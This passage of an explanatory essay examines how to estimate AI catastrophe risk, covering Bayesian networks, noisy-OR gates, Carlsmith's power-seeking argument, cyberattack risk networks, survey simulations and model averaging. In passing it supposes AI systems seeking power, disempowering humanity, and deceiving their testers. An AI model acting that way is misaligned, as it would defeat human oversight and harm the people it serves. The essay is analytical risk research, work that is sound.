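These versions all treat 0.40, 0.65 and 0.40 as marginal probabilities. If Carlsmith conditioned properly, the tables should reproduce 0.65 and 0.40 as the probabilities of premises 4 and 5 *given the earlier premises*. Setting premise 4 at 0.70 and 0.30 and premise 5 at 0.42 and 0.07 does this and returns the total to 5.1%, with the common factor still in the diagram. So a common factor alone is not a reason to double his estimate.

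### Conditioning on evidence

Once the tables are complete, the forecaster can fix any variable at its observed state and recompute the probabilities of the others. Simply multiplying the probabilities of the premises leaves no obvious place for evidence that bears on several premises at once. Suppose developers run a safety test that advanced systems fail 80% of the time in a hard world and 40% of the time in an easy one. The forecaster adds the test result as a new variable, with an arrow to it from the common factor.

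A failure doubles the odds of a hard world from 1:1 to 2:1 and raises the total from 10.4% to 13.8%. A pass lowers the probability of a hard world to 25% and the total to 5.3%. Before the test, the chance of a failure is 60%, so the two possible totals, weighted by their chances, average to 10.4%. Otherwise, she could change her estimate just by planning to run the test.

Once a disaster has occurred, evidence about one possible cause can also change the probability of another, even if the two causes are independent. Suppose a disaster could come from AI systems seeking power or from criminals using AI, each of which has a 10% chance of occurring and, if it occurs, a 50% chance of producing the disaster. If the disaster happens, the probability that systems were seeking power rises from 10% to 54%. If investigators then find that criminals were using AI, it falls to 14%. *Learning noisy-OR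 Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023) uses the standard name for this effect, "explaining away". The effect matters for Carlsmith's premise 4 because a trillion dollars of damage is evidence about misaligned AI only to the extent that other explanations are unlikely.

### Routes outside the chain

*Abstraction in Belief Networks* (2013), a paper on networks for diagnosis, defines a leak term as the probability that an effect is present when all of its modelled causes are absent. If there is a 2% chance of catastrophe in worlds where Carlsmith's chain fails, the total becomes

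$$0.051 + 0.949 \times 0.02 = 7.0\%.$$

That is about the top of the range Carlsmith reached by adding a percentage point or two by judgement. With the common factor included, the same leak raises the total from 10.4% to 12.2%.

With a 2% leak, the total can't fall below 2%, even for a chain of twenty stages, however small the product of its stages. This protects against one part of the multiple stage fallacy, but it relies on a number that can't be checked against the rest of the network, because the leak covers whatever the forecaster failed to write down. If she set it at 5%, the total would be 9.9%, and nearly half of that would come from catastrophes she hadn't described.

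She can instead describe some of the routes and give each its own node. The difficulty is that the table for the outcome doubles with every parent. Five routes need 32 numbers and ten need 1,024, many of them for combinations that nobody has ever thought about. A noisy-OR gate replaces the table with one number per cause, $\lambda_i$, the probability that cause $i$ produces the effect when it acts alone. With a leak of $\lambda_0$, the formula is

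$$P(\text{effect}) = 1 - (1-\lambda_0)\prod_{i\ \text{present}} (1-\lambda_i).$$

In a noisy-OR gate, the effect fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it. Suppose a major AI accident has three possible causes, each with its own chance of producing the accident if present: a system deceives its testers (30%), operators switch off safeguards to save time (20%), or thieves copy the system (10%). Suppose also that unlisted causes have a 2% chance of producing an accident, called the leak. The chance of an accident is then 45% if the first two causes are present and 51% if all three are. The gate needs four numbers here instead of the eight in a full probability table, and it would need 11 for ten causes.

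The noisy-OR shortcut can be accurate. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) tests it on a network about root disorders in plants. The modellers already had all eight probabilities for an effect with three causes, and the noisy-OR gate produced nearly the same table. An extended version of the gate replaced a table of 54 numbers with 10 numbers.

But a noisy-OR gate assumes that each cause acts separately, without reinforcing the others. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* argues that causes seldom behave this way in the networks people want to build. In the accident example, switching off safeguards may do great harm if the system is already deceptive but little otherwise. The paper proposes asking an expert for the relative strength of each cause and for full probabilities in a limited set of cases, so the number of questions grows in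 proportion to the number of causes.

A *noisy-AND* gate, which *Intelligent tutoring systems by Bayesian nets with noisy gates* (2024) also describes, fits a staged argument more closely. The outcome normally requires every condition, but each missing condition has some chance of not mattering. The forecaster can set this chance separately for each premise, whereas a single leak term lumps all the exceptions together. The earlier calculation was a gate of this kind because it used 15% in place of 40% when incentives were weak, which is equivalent to a 37.5% chance that the missing incentives don't matter. For illustration, giving each of Carlsmith's first four premises a 5% chance of not mattering raises the total to 5.9%. Premises 5 and 6 must still hold because they define the outcome.

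### Networks for AI-enabled cyberattacks

In the illustrations so far, one person invents all the numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to get theirs from experts and data in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine networks for attacks in which people use AI, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. The networks estimate expected damage per year in dollars. None of them includes an AI system that seeks power for itself.

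Expected damage is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. The chance of success is estimated in stages, which Murray and colleagues took from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving through a victim's network. They kept the tactics whose failure would stop the attack, asked for the chance of each given success at the one before, and multiplied these chances. They used an OR node to combine techniques when an attacker needs only one of them to work and can try them all. For two independent techniques, the chance that at least one works is $P(A) + P(B) - P(A)P(B)$.

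Each network starts with scores on two tests of AI hacking ability. Cybench has 40 problems in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. Arrows run from the scores to the steps of the attack and to the other quantities. A score works much like the "hard" and "easy" worlds above, because a more capable AI can make several steps more likely at once. Averaging over an uncertain score makes the steps dependent. Fixing the score, as the modellers did for their main results, removes that source of dependence, and any remaining links between steps have to be in the conditional probabilities the experts gave.

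The team estimated the risk without AI from published data, case studies and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. In each of two rounds, every expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. Between rounds, the experts discussed their answers in an online workshop. This one scenario required 50 sets of estimates per person per round, even though the team skipped any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

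For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The team fitted a curve to each set of estimates. They used beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1, for probabilities, and a related curve defined by a lowest, a most likely and a highest value for quantities such as the number of attackers. They then ran each network many times. Each run set the test scores, picked one expert at random, drew a value for every quantity from that expert's curves, and calculated the damage. Using the same expert throughout a run preserves that person's optimism or pessimism across all the steps. Together, the runs produce a distribution of possible damage.

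With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and higher still with an AI that could solve every task on both tests. No single quantity explained the increases across scenarios. Damage fell in two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large businesses. The language model's stated rationale was that current AI tools might hinder such skilled attackers. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline estimates. This cut off the long upper tails and lowered the averages, so at least part of the fall came from the estimation method.

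Both groups estimated only one scenario in common, which provides a rough check on the other estimates. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. After multiplication, the two groups' figures for the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. One human expert also gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently having ignored it. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

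They also describe the networks as "somewhat underparameterized". The tables are enough to calculate the chance that an attack succeeds, but not to answer arbitrary questions, such as how success at one tactic changes the chance of success at another. A takeover network with the same design would give the product of its stages and little more. It couldn't show how much a trillion dollars of damage should change anyone's view of whether alignment is difficult.

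*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set thresholds for when an AI system's contribution to cybercrime becomes intolerable. It includes defenders in the network, a step Murray and colleagues left for later work. The paper works through phishing as a case study but doesn't propose a definitive threshold.

### Limits of the method

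Several of the people behind both projects then held a workshop with 22 experts on how to model AI risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the workshop and describes what Bayesian networks can't yet do.

A standard network can't directly represent feedback because its arrows can't form loops. In Carlsmith's story, damage by AI systems provokes a response, which affects later damage. A modeller can handle this by making a separate copy of each variable for each period, so that damage in 2035 affects the response in 2036, which affects damage in 2037. But the extra variables all need probability tables, and Jackson and colleagues expect the added uncertainty to be substantial. Most current models leave time out and describe one typical attack on defenders who don't adapt.

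Modeling dependence takes a lot of work even without feedback, because any pair of quantities might be linked. Five quantities have 10 pairs, Carlsmith's six premises have 15, and ten quantities have 45. Most current models assume independence instead. The workshop paper describes this assumption as rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) makes the same criticism of published attempts to quantify AI risk.

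Yet modelling the links can make the estimate worse, because each link may need new parameters that are too uncertain to make it worth adding. The hard-and-easy example has this weakness. It links three premises through only one variable, but it replaces three probabilities with seven, and totals of 2.2%, 6.5% and 10.4% are all compatible with the same three averages. Many participants doubted that more detailed models were worth building on so little data, because the detail can give a false impression of accuracy.

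There is no record of AI catastrophes to check a model against, so Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of the model, for example by running a trial of how much AI helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the model's estimate for that step. They also suggest checking whether the ranking of the most important variables stays stable when the inputs change, though a model can pass this check and still be wrong.

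Modellers can only work through a few of the possible scenarios, so their totals are often closer to lower bounds than to best estimates. In cybersecurity, they can choose from a shared catalogue of attack steps. The workshop paper finds no equivalent for loss of control, so two teams modelling a takeover might not agree on which variables to include.

### Published models of AI takeover

Several groups have drawn the structure of a takeover without filling in the probability tables. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses fault trees, which trace an outcome back to the combinations of events that could cause it, and influence diagrams, which add the decisions people could make to prevent it. It argues that these diagrams are useful for communication and planning even without numbers. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the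 main disagreements about catastrophic AI risk in software that can take probability estimates. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from a superintelligent system to human extinction through bioweapons and drones, and notes that people who discuss sudden loss of control tend not to build risk models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, intend the method behind the cyber networks to cover loss of control too, but have tested it mostly on cyberattacks.

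Other projects take their numbers from Carlsmith. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns his report into an interactive probabilistic model. Meyer's (2025) master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes software that uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks, and uses Carlsmith's argument as the main test. The thesis also shows how easily numbers can be misreported. Its chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists Carlsmith's six probabilities as 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%, with a result of about 5%. Those figures differ from the ones in his report, and their product is 6.4%, not 5%.

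At least one published Bayesian network of takeover risk gives its own totals. It appears in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by TD_Pilditch, who specialises in modelling inference and disclaims expertise in AI. The network's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI is 1.68% by 2070, give or take 1.25 percentage points, and 6.53% by 2100. If someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, the estimated risk by that date is 5.32%. The post presents the model as an illustration of the method. Its probability tables draw on published estimates, without even a small expert panel like the nine-person one used for the ransomware network.

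The 1.68% is about a third of Carlsmith's figure, but much of the difference comes from the inputs. Dividing 1.68% by 5.32% implies roughly a 32% chance of AGI by 2070, assuming there is no risk without AGI. Carlsmith puts the chance that APS systems will be feasible by the same date at 65%. AGI and APS systems are defined differently, but using his 65% would raise the network's total to about 3.5%.

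A small example in the same post has a similar problem. It starts with a 30% chance that AGI is feasible and an 80% chance that someone builds it if so, which gives 24%. Then it adds a variable for incentives, with a 60% chance that they are present. If AGI is feasible, the chance that someone builds it is 90% with incentives and 5% without, and the answer drops to 17%. TD_Pilditch treats the gap as an error caused by leaving incentives out. But the new figures imply a 56% chance of building AGI if it is feasible ($0.60 \times 0.90 + 0.40 \times 0.05$), and the simpler version would also have given 17% if it had used 56% instead of 80%. Thinking about incentives may be a good reason to abandon the 80%, but the answer then changes because the forecaster has revised that estimate, not because she has added a variable.

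## Replacing each premise's number with a range

Carlsmith's single figure of 40% for premise 3 looks more exact than the judgement behind it. He acknowledged this by trying low and high values for every premise. A second-order distribution does this more systematically by replacing the single number with a range of possible values, each given a weight. A common choice is the logit-normal distribution, in which the log-odds follow a bell curve. If the curve for premise 3 is centred on 40% and has a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale, there is about a two-thirds chance that the value lies between 20% and 64%.

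The spread can represent disagreement between people or how far one forecaster expects her view to move once she learns more. For a single premise, the spread doesn't change the probability she should act on. If she is about to learn a fact that will move her probability to either 10% or 70%, with equal chances, her probability today is the average, 40%.

The forecaster usually multiplies the ranges by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws one value for each premise from its range, multiplies the six values, records the product and repeats the process several thousand times. The recorded products show how widely the overall estimate could vary, and their mean and median can be far apart.

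### Why the median falls when the mean does not

Suppose each of six premises has a probability of either 0.3 or 0.9, with equal chances, and the computer draws each one independently. Each premise's probability averages 0.6, and the product depends only on how many of the six draws are 0.9.

| Premises at 0.9 | Share of draws | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 0.7% |
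| 3 | 31.3% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 17.7% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 53.1% |

The median product is 2.0%, but the mean is 4.7%, the same result the forecaster gets by multiplying six figures of 0.6. About two thirds of the draws are below the mean. The 11% of draws with five or six high values account for more than half of the mean.

The mean stays put because of a rule about products. For any two uncertain quantities $X$ and $Y$,

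$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X, Y),$$

where $E$ stands for the mean and the covariance measures how far the two tend to be high or low together. Independent quantities have a covariance of zero, so the mean of their product is the product of their means. Applying the rule one premise at a time extends it to all six.

The median behaves differently because a low draw shrinks the product by a larger factor than an equally distant high draw raises it. Compared with 0.6, a draw of 0.3 halves the product, while a draw of 0.9 raises it by only half. One of each gives 0.27, whereas two draws of 0.6 give 0.36. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the six premises' logarithms, and a sum of several independent terms tends to be roughly symmetrical, with its median near its mean. The median product is therefore close to the product of the premises' *geometric* means. A geometric mean is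 below the ordinary mean whenever the values vary. For 0.3 and 0.9 it is $\sqrt{0.27} = 0.52$, and six of those multiply to 2.0%.

Some ranges break this tendency. If each premise's probability has a 90% chance of being 0.9 and a 10% chance of being 0.1, the mean product is 30% but the median is 53%, because more than half of the draws contain no 0.1.

Now suppose that one coin toss sets all six premises, so that they are all 0.3 or all 0.9. The product is 0.07% half the time and 53.1% the other half, and its mean is 26.6%. Each premise's average is unchanged, so the whole increase from 4.7% comes from covariance. Covariance is also why the common factor of hard and easy worlds doubled the estimate in the running example.

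Six premises that each have a marginal probability of 0.6 can have a joint probability of 4.7% or 26.6%, because marginal probabilities don't include the dependence between premises. If one coin toss sets all six probabilities to either 0.9 or 0.3, the conditional probabilities, each given the earlier premises, are 0.60, 0.75, 0.84, 0.88, 0.89 and 0.90, which multiply to 26.6%. Putting correlated ranges around these conditional probabilities would count the dependence twice.

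### Ranges around Carlsmith's figures

The same exercise works on the running example. For illustration, suppose each premise's log-odds move up or down by a fixed amount with equal probability, either separately or in one shared shift.

| Size of the shift in log-odds | Separate shifts: mean | Separate shifts: median | One shared shift: mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 3.0% | 13.2% |
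| 2 | 3.8% | 0.6% | 28.8% |

A shift of 2 is very large, putting premise 3 at either 8% or 83%. With separate shifts of that size, the median falls to about an eighth of the original estimate, while the mean falls by only a quarter. The mean falls because equal steps up and down in log-odds are not equal steps in probability. For example, a shift of 1 moves premise 2 from 80% to either 92% or 60%, which average 76%. If the ranges kept each premise's mean at Carlsmith's figure, the mean total would stay at 5.1%.

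As with the dependence scale, the last column only corrects Carlsmith's estimate if he failed to condition.

### Froolow's survey and simulation

Froolow (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argued that using ranges greatly lowers the estimate. Froolow is the pseudonym of a writer with a background in health economics, where analysts routinely model uncertainty about their inputs. He wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making body that put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if anyone builds AGI. The fund had said that 3% would be low enough to change its direction.

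He searched two online forums for models of AI catastrophe with a probability at every step, and found Carlsmith's and ten reviews that gave different probabilities for its steps. None exactly fitted the fund's question, which assumed AGI and had no 2070 deadline, so he ran his own survey of people in online communities that discuss AI risk. Forty-two people answered, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. He dropped Carlsmith's feasibility premise and added one to exclude cases where somebody deliberately gives an AGI a catastrophic task.

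| Premise, given AGI and all earlier premises | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
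| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Respondents gave single numbers, so the range for each premise is the spread of their answers. Froolow took his sampling method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. For each simulated estimate, the computer makes a separate random pick from the respondents' answers to each of the six questions, then multiplies the six answers together. It repeats this 5,000 times.

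About half of the simulated totals were under 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. Froolow summarised them with the geometric mean of odds, which averages the log-odds and converts the result back to a probability, and got 1.6%. He presented this as the community's best guess after accounting for uncertainty, but he put more weight on the finding that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

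The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% depends on which average he uses. The figures in the survey table are geometric means of odds. Multiplying the ordinary averages of the same answers gives 9.74%, and the ordinary average of the 5,000 simulated totals is 9.65%. With ordinary averages, adding the ranges changes almost nothing, because the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages.

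Combining people's estimates by the geometric mean of odds gives different answers depending on whether it is done before or after multiplying the premises. Suppose two people put a premise at 1% and 99%, and both put a second premise at 50%. Combining their estimates of the first premise gives 50%, so the product is 25%. Multiplying first gives totals of 0.5% and 49.5%, which combine to 6.6%. This is lower because the 99% no longer offsets the 1%. One premise near 0% is enough to bring a total near 0%, but a total can be near 100% only if every premise is. The ordinary average is 25% either way.

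Froolow's other checks don't address this. When he varied Carlsmith's figures by at most 1%, the simulation reproduced Carlsmith's answer, which confirms that it works when there is little uncertainty. Merging some premises to leave four made very low totals rarer but didn't change the geometric mean much. Restricting the survey to experts left 35–40% of totals below 3%. At a reader's suggestion, he also dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question. This raised the geometric mean to about 7%, so a few very low answers produce much of the effect.

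### What mixing respondents removes

Sampling each premise from a different respondent removes any correlation between people's answers to different premises. In the earlier example of six premises at 0.3 or 0.9, the answers could come from two people, an optimist who says 0.3 for every premise and a pessimist who says 0.9. The optimist's answers multiply to a risk of 0.07% and the pessimist's to 53.1%, so their average is 26.6%. Mixing their answers produces 64 combinations, only two of which match what either person believes, and the average falls to 4.7%.

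Froolow's respondents were less uniform than that, but mixing their answers still changed the result. In reply to a reader, he multiplied each respondent's six answers together. The mean of these products was about 17.3%, compared with 9.65% after mixing. The geometric mean of odds differed less, at 2.3% compared with 1.6% after mixing. Some respondents had skipped questions, so the comparison is approximate. He considered the difference tolerable for a quantity uncertain by a factor of ten or more. It probably is for the geometric mean, but independent sampling nearly halved the arithmetic mean.

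Perhaps not every link between a person's answers should be kept. A pessimist may give high numbers throughout because she believes, for instance, that advanced systems are very hard to control, and the link then reflects her view of the world. Or her numbers may be high only because she has a gloomy temperament, in which case her answers share an error. Mixing different people's answers would hide that error without correcting it, because her high answers would stay in the pool. Murray and colleagues kept the links in their cyberattack networks by using one expert's answers throughout each simulation run.

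### A model with fitted curves

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, published by Martin and colleagues in 2023, applies similar ranges to Carlsmith's own six premises. Its interactive model uses estimates from the reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to assess his report. For each premise, the model fits a logit-normal curve with the same spread in log-odds as the reviewers' answers. Users can centre the curves on the reviewers' medians, on one person's figures or on their own, and also give weight to outside views.

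When the ranges are centred on Carlsmith's figures, widening them lowers the median total probability from 5% to about 0.75%. The mean falls only slightly. Martin and colleagues attribute this decline to holding each premise's median fixed, and found that it disappears when they hold the means fixed instead. They sample the premises independently, though they say the real covariances are probably not zero.

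They therefore reject the idea that uncertainty makes the world safer, and they explain convincingly why the method worked for the Fermi paradox. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wanted the probability that the galaxy contains no other civilisation we could detect. Their equation gives a *number* of civilisations. If the range for that number is wide, there can be a large chance that it is below one even when its average is huge, so the lower end of the distribution is the right place to look. With Carlsmith's premises, each simulated total is already a probability of catastrophe. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 2% or 40%, the risk before the toss is the average, 21%, and the chance of getting 2% doesn't measure that risk.

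Two figures in the model seem inconsistent. The median of the reviewers' estimates for catastrophe is 9.15%, but the curves fitted to their answers give a median below 1%. Martin and colleagues interpret the lower median as a 50% chance that an expert would put the risk below 1%.

Independent sampling explains most of this gap if the reviewers disagree widely enough. If a single draw moved all six curves together, the premises would all be above their medians or all below. Half of the products would then be above the product of the medians, so the median total would equal that product. Sampling the premises separately lowers the median total. In the running example, separate shifts of 2 in log-odds cut the median by a factor of eight, and the gap here is a factor of nine or more.

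A single tiny estimate can also pull down the median total when answers are swapped between reviewers. Swapping can't change the geometric mean of the totals, because the same numbers are multiplied in a different order. After enough mixing, the median ends up near that geometric mean, which is sensitive to very low values. For example, five hypothetical reviewers with totals of 50%, 20%, 9%, 1% and 0.0001% have a median of 9% and a geometric mean of about 1%.

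The shape of the fitted curves may also contribute, since one extreme answer widens the whole curve. Some reviewers rejected the six-part breakdown and gave no total, so the two medians may cover slightly different groups of people. In any case, the "50% chance" is a misreading, because it treats a product of answers sampled from separate curves as an expert's opinion. The experts' own totals have a median of 9.15%.

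The effect reverses if humanity survives only when several conditions all hold. Martin and colleagues give the example of a world where superintelligence is fatal unless people first solve six technical problems. If a separate coin toss sets each problem's chance of being solved at 0.3 or 0.9, the risk of catastrophe has a mean of 95.3% and a median of 98.0%, so uncertainty raises the estimate for anyone who reports the median. The effect of correlation also reverses, because using one coin toss for all six problems lowers the mean risk to 73.4%.

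The reversal requires replacing Carlsmith's claim that catastrophe takes several failures with the claim that safety takes several successes. Negating the premises isn't enough, because subtracting every sampled value from 1 describes the same worlds and leaves the distribution of the total unchanged.

### Which average should a decision use?

For a decision that depends on the chance of catastrophe, the mean is the right summary of one forecaster's ranges. The chance of an event is the average of its chances in the different possible cases, weighted by how likely each case is, and expected losses are averaged the same way. Suppose a safety measure costs 3 units and would prevent a loss of 100. With six independent premises, each equally likely to have a probability of 0.3 or 0.9, the mean risk is 4.7%. The measure is therefore worth buying, although the median risk of 2.0% would suggest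 otherwise. Buying it once in each of the 64 equally likely combinations would cost 192 units and prevent an expected loss of 299.

The rest of the distribution is useful when the forecaster can learn something before she acts. If one coin toss sets all six premises, the risk is 26.6%, but research that revealed the result would move it to 0.07% or 53.1%. She might then drop an expensive precaution or adopt a much stronger one. Froolow similarly recommends that funders spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low and prepare a plan for each case. This advice doesn't depend on the 1.6%, but it assumes that the spread reflects facts somebody could discover. A survey of 42 people measures how much they disagree, and calling its simulated totals "worlds" makes that disagreement sound more like knowledge than it is.

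The case for the geometric mean of odds comes from a different task, combining forecasts from several people. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* supports the ordinary average and gives the example of two experts who put an event at 10% and 1%. The ordinary average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right and nobody can tell which, 5.5% is correct. But often both have some of the relevant evidence, and an expert who gives a very low number may know something the other doesn't. If the second expert said 0.1%, the ordinary average would fall only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall to 1.0%.

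The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether forecasts are combined before or after they are updated on new evidence. Suppose both experts see a result that doubles the odds of the event. The geometric mean of odds gives 6.3% in either order, while the ordinary average gives 10.4% if the forecasts are combined first and 10.1% if they are updated first. The geometric mean of odds was also more accurate than the ordinary average or the median when Satopää and colleagues compared ways of combining answers from 1,300 forecasters on 69 geopolitical questions in 2014.

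The drawback of combining estimates with the geometric mean of odds is that one very low estimate can outweigh a high one. If two equally credible models put a risk at 50% and at 0.0001%, the geometric mean of odds gives 0.1%. Yet if one of the two models is right, there is a 50% chance that the risk is 50%, so the overall risk is about 25%.

None of these arguments supports 1.6%. The forecasts in the geopolitical study were people's actual views, whereas Froolow's 5,000 totals are mostly combinations that no respondent believed. He should keep each person's answers together when combining the respondents' views with the geometric mean of odds, which gives 2.3%, or use their direct estimates of the whole risk, which average 23.2%. The choice between those two figures affects the estimate far more than the ranges do.

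## Averaging over rival causal models

A forecaster who puts ranges around Carlsmith's six probabilities still assumes that his list of premises is right. But catastrophe may not need six things to go wrong, or the argument may rest on a mistake about how AI will develop. She can allow for these possibilities by writing down several causal models, estimating the risk under each, and averaging the results.

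### The mixture formula

Let $C$ be an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and let $M_1, \dots, M_k$ be rival models, exactly one of which is right. If $C$ happens, it happens in a world where one of the models holds, so the forecaster can split its probability into parts that don't overlap and apply the chain rule to each part:

$$P(C) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(C \wedge M_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(M_i)\,P(C \mid M_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i r_i.$$

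Here $w_i$ is the model weight, her credence that model $i$ is right, and $r_i$ is the risk of catastrophe if it is. The weights add up to 1. If she puts a weight of 0.8 on a model that gives a 5% risk and 0.2 on one that gives 30%, the total risk is $4\% + 6\% = 10\%$.

The total risk can't be lower than any single product $w_i r_i$, because the other models' products can't be negative. Giving a weight of 0.1 to a model with a 50% risk therefore contributes five percentage points to the total, about as much as Carlsmith's whole estimate.

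The formula requires every $r_i$ to be the probability of the same event by the same date. It also requires the models to be mutually exclusive, which is awkward because every model simplifies and two simplifications can both be good enough. For example, Carlsmith's six-premise chain and his three-premise version divide the same argument differently. They give 5.1% and 4.6%, so any average of the two lies between those figures.

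### The chance that an argument is unsound

The simplest mixture has two terms, one for the case where an argument is sound and one for the case where it isn't. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed it for risks that scientists consider extremely unlikely. Let $X$ be the catastrophe, $A$ the claim that the argument is sound, and $q$ the chance that it is not. Then

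$$P(X) = (1-q)\,P(X \mid A) + q\,P(X \mid \neg A).$$

A risk report gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of a catastrophe $X$ if the report's argument $A$ is sound. Suppose this probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

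Rearranging the formula shows which way the correction goes:

$$P(X) - P(X \mid A) = q\,\big[P(X \mid \neg A) - P(X \mid A)\big].$$

Accounting for the chance that an argument is flawed raises the estimate if the risk in that case is higher than the argument's own figure, and lowers it if the risk is lower. When the figure is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. But the risk could be much higher or much lower than Carlsmith's 5.1%, so knowing that his argument may be wrong isn't enough to decide whether to raise that figure.

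Ord and colleagues expect the correction to matter little for moderate probabilities, perhaps changing 10% to 10.001%. That holds if a flaw is very unlikely, as it may be in well-tested physics. They divide the ways an argument can fail into its background theory, the model built on that theory, and the calculations. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because his background theory left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had a sound theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

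Anyone can check Carlsmith's calculation in a minute, so almost all the doubt is about the theory and model. If, for illustration, there is a 90% chance that his general picture of power-seeking systems is adequate and, given that, an 80% chance that the six premises capture it well, the argument has a 72% chance of being sound. If the risk is 20% when the argument fails, the total risk is 9.3%. If it is 0.5%, the total is 3.8%. With these weights, the total can't fall below 3.7%, even if there is no risk when the argument fails, but it could in principle rise above 30%.

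These illustrative chances of failure are far higher than those in the paper, which are based on how often journals retract articles. One statistical estimate puts the retraction rate between 0.1% and 1% if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many never lead to a retraction. They describe a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which had about 30 steps and put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, which any living observer would see no matter how dangerous the universe was. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore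 still have a true conclusion, so $P(X \mid \neg A)$ needs a separate estimate.

Independent arguments for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt. If two such arguments each have a 28% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is about 8%. But arguments about AI risk tend to share assumptions about what advanced systems will be like, and a mistake in those assumptions would weaken all of them.

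### A model in which survival is the narrow target

Soares has a different causal model from Carlsmith's. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), he put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI at over 90% "in our lifetimes". He thinks survival requires a series of successes, though he had found that people took him to be predicting an unlikely series of failures. He sorts the successes into three groups.

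- **The state of the world:** There has to be some way of using an early, alignable AI to stop others from destroying the world, and a leading organisation has to know of it and accept it. That organisation needs time, which probably means a lead of several years or very cautious rivals, and governments must not get in the way.
- **Technical work:** Alignment researchers have to be central to how the AI is built, foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have a real AGI to study.
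- **The organisation:** Its staff have to care about alignment in the right way and tell real solutions from fake ones under great time pressure. They must also avoid leaking the technology or splitting into rival groups.

Soares gives no probability for any item. He anticipates the reply that he is committing the multiple stage fallacy in reverse, and he accepts that the items are correlated. A world that can solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. However many problems he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks that chance is small, and cites the American response to COVID-19, in which the federal government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He also cites the AI field,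 where only a tiny fraction of researchers work on alignment and most of those, in his view, don't engage with the lethal problems.

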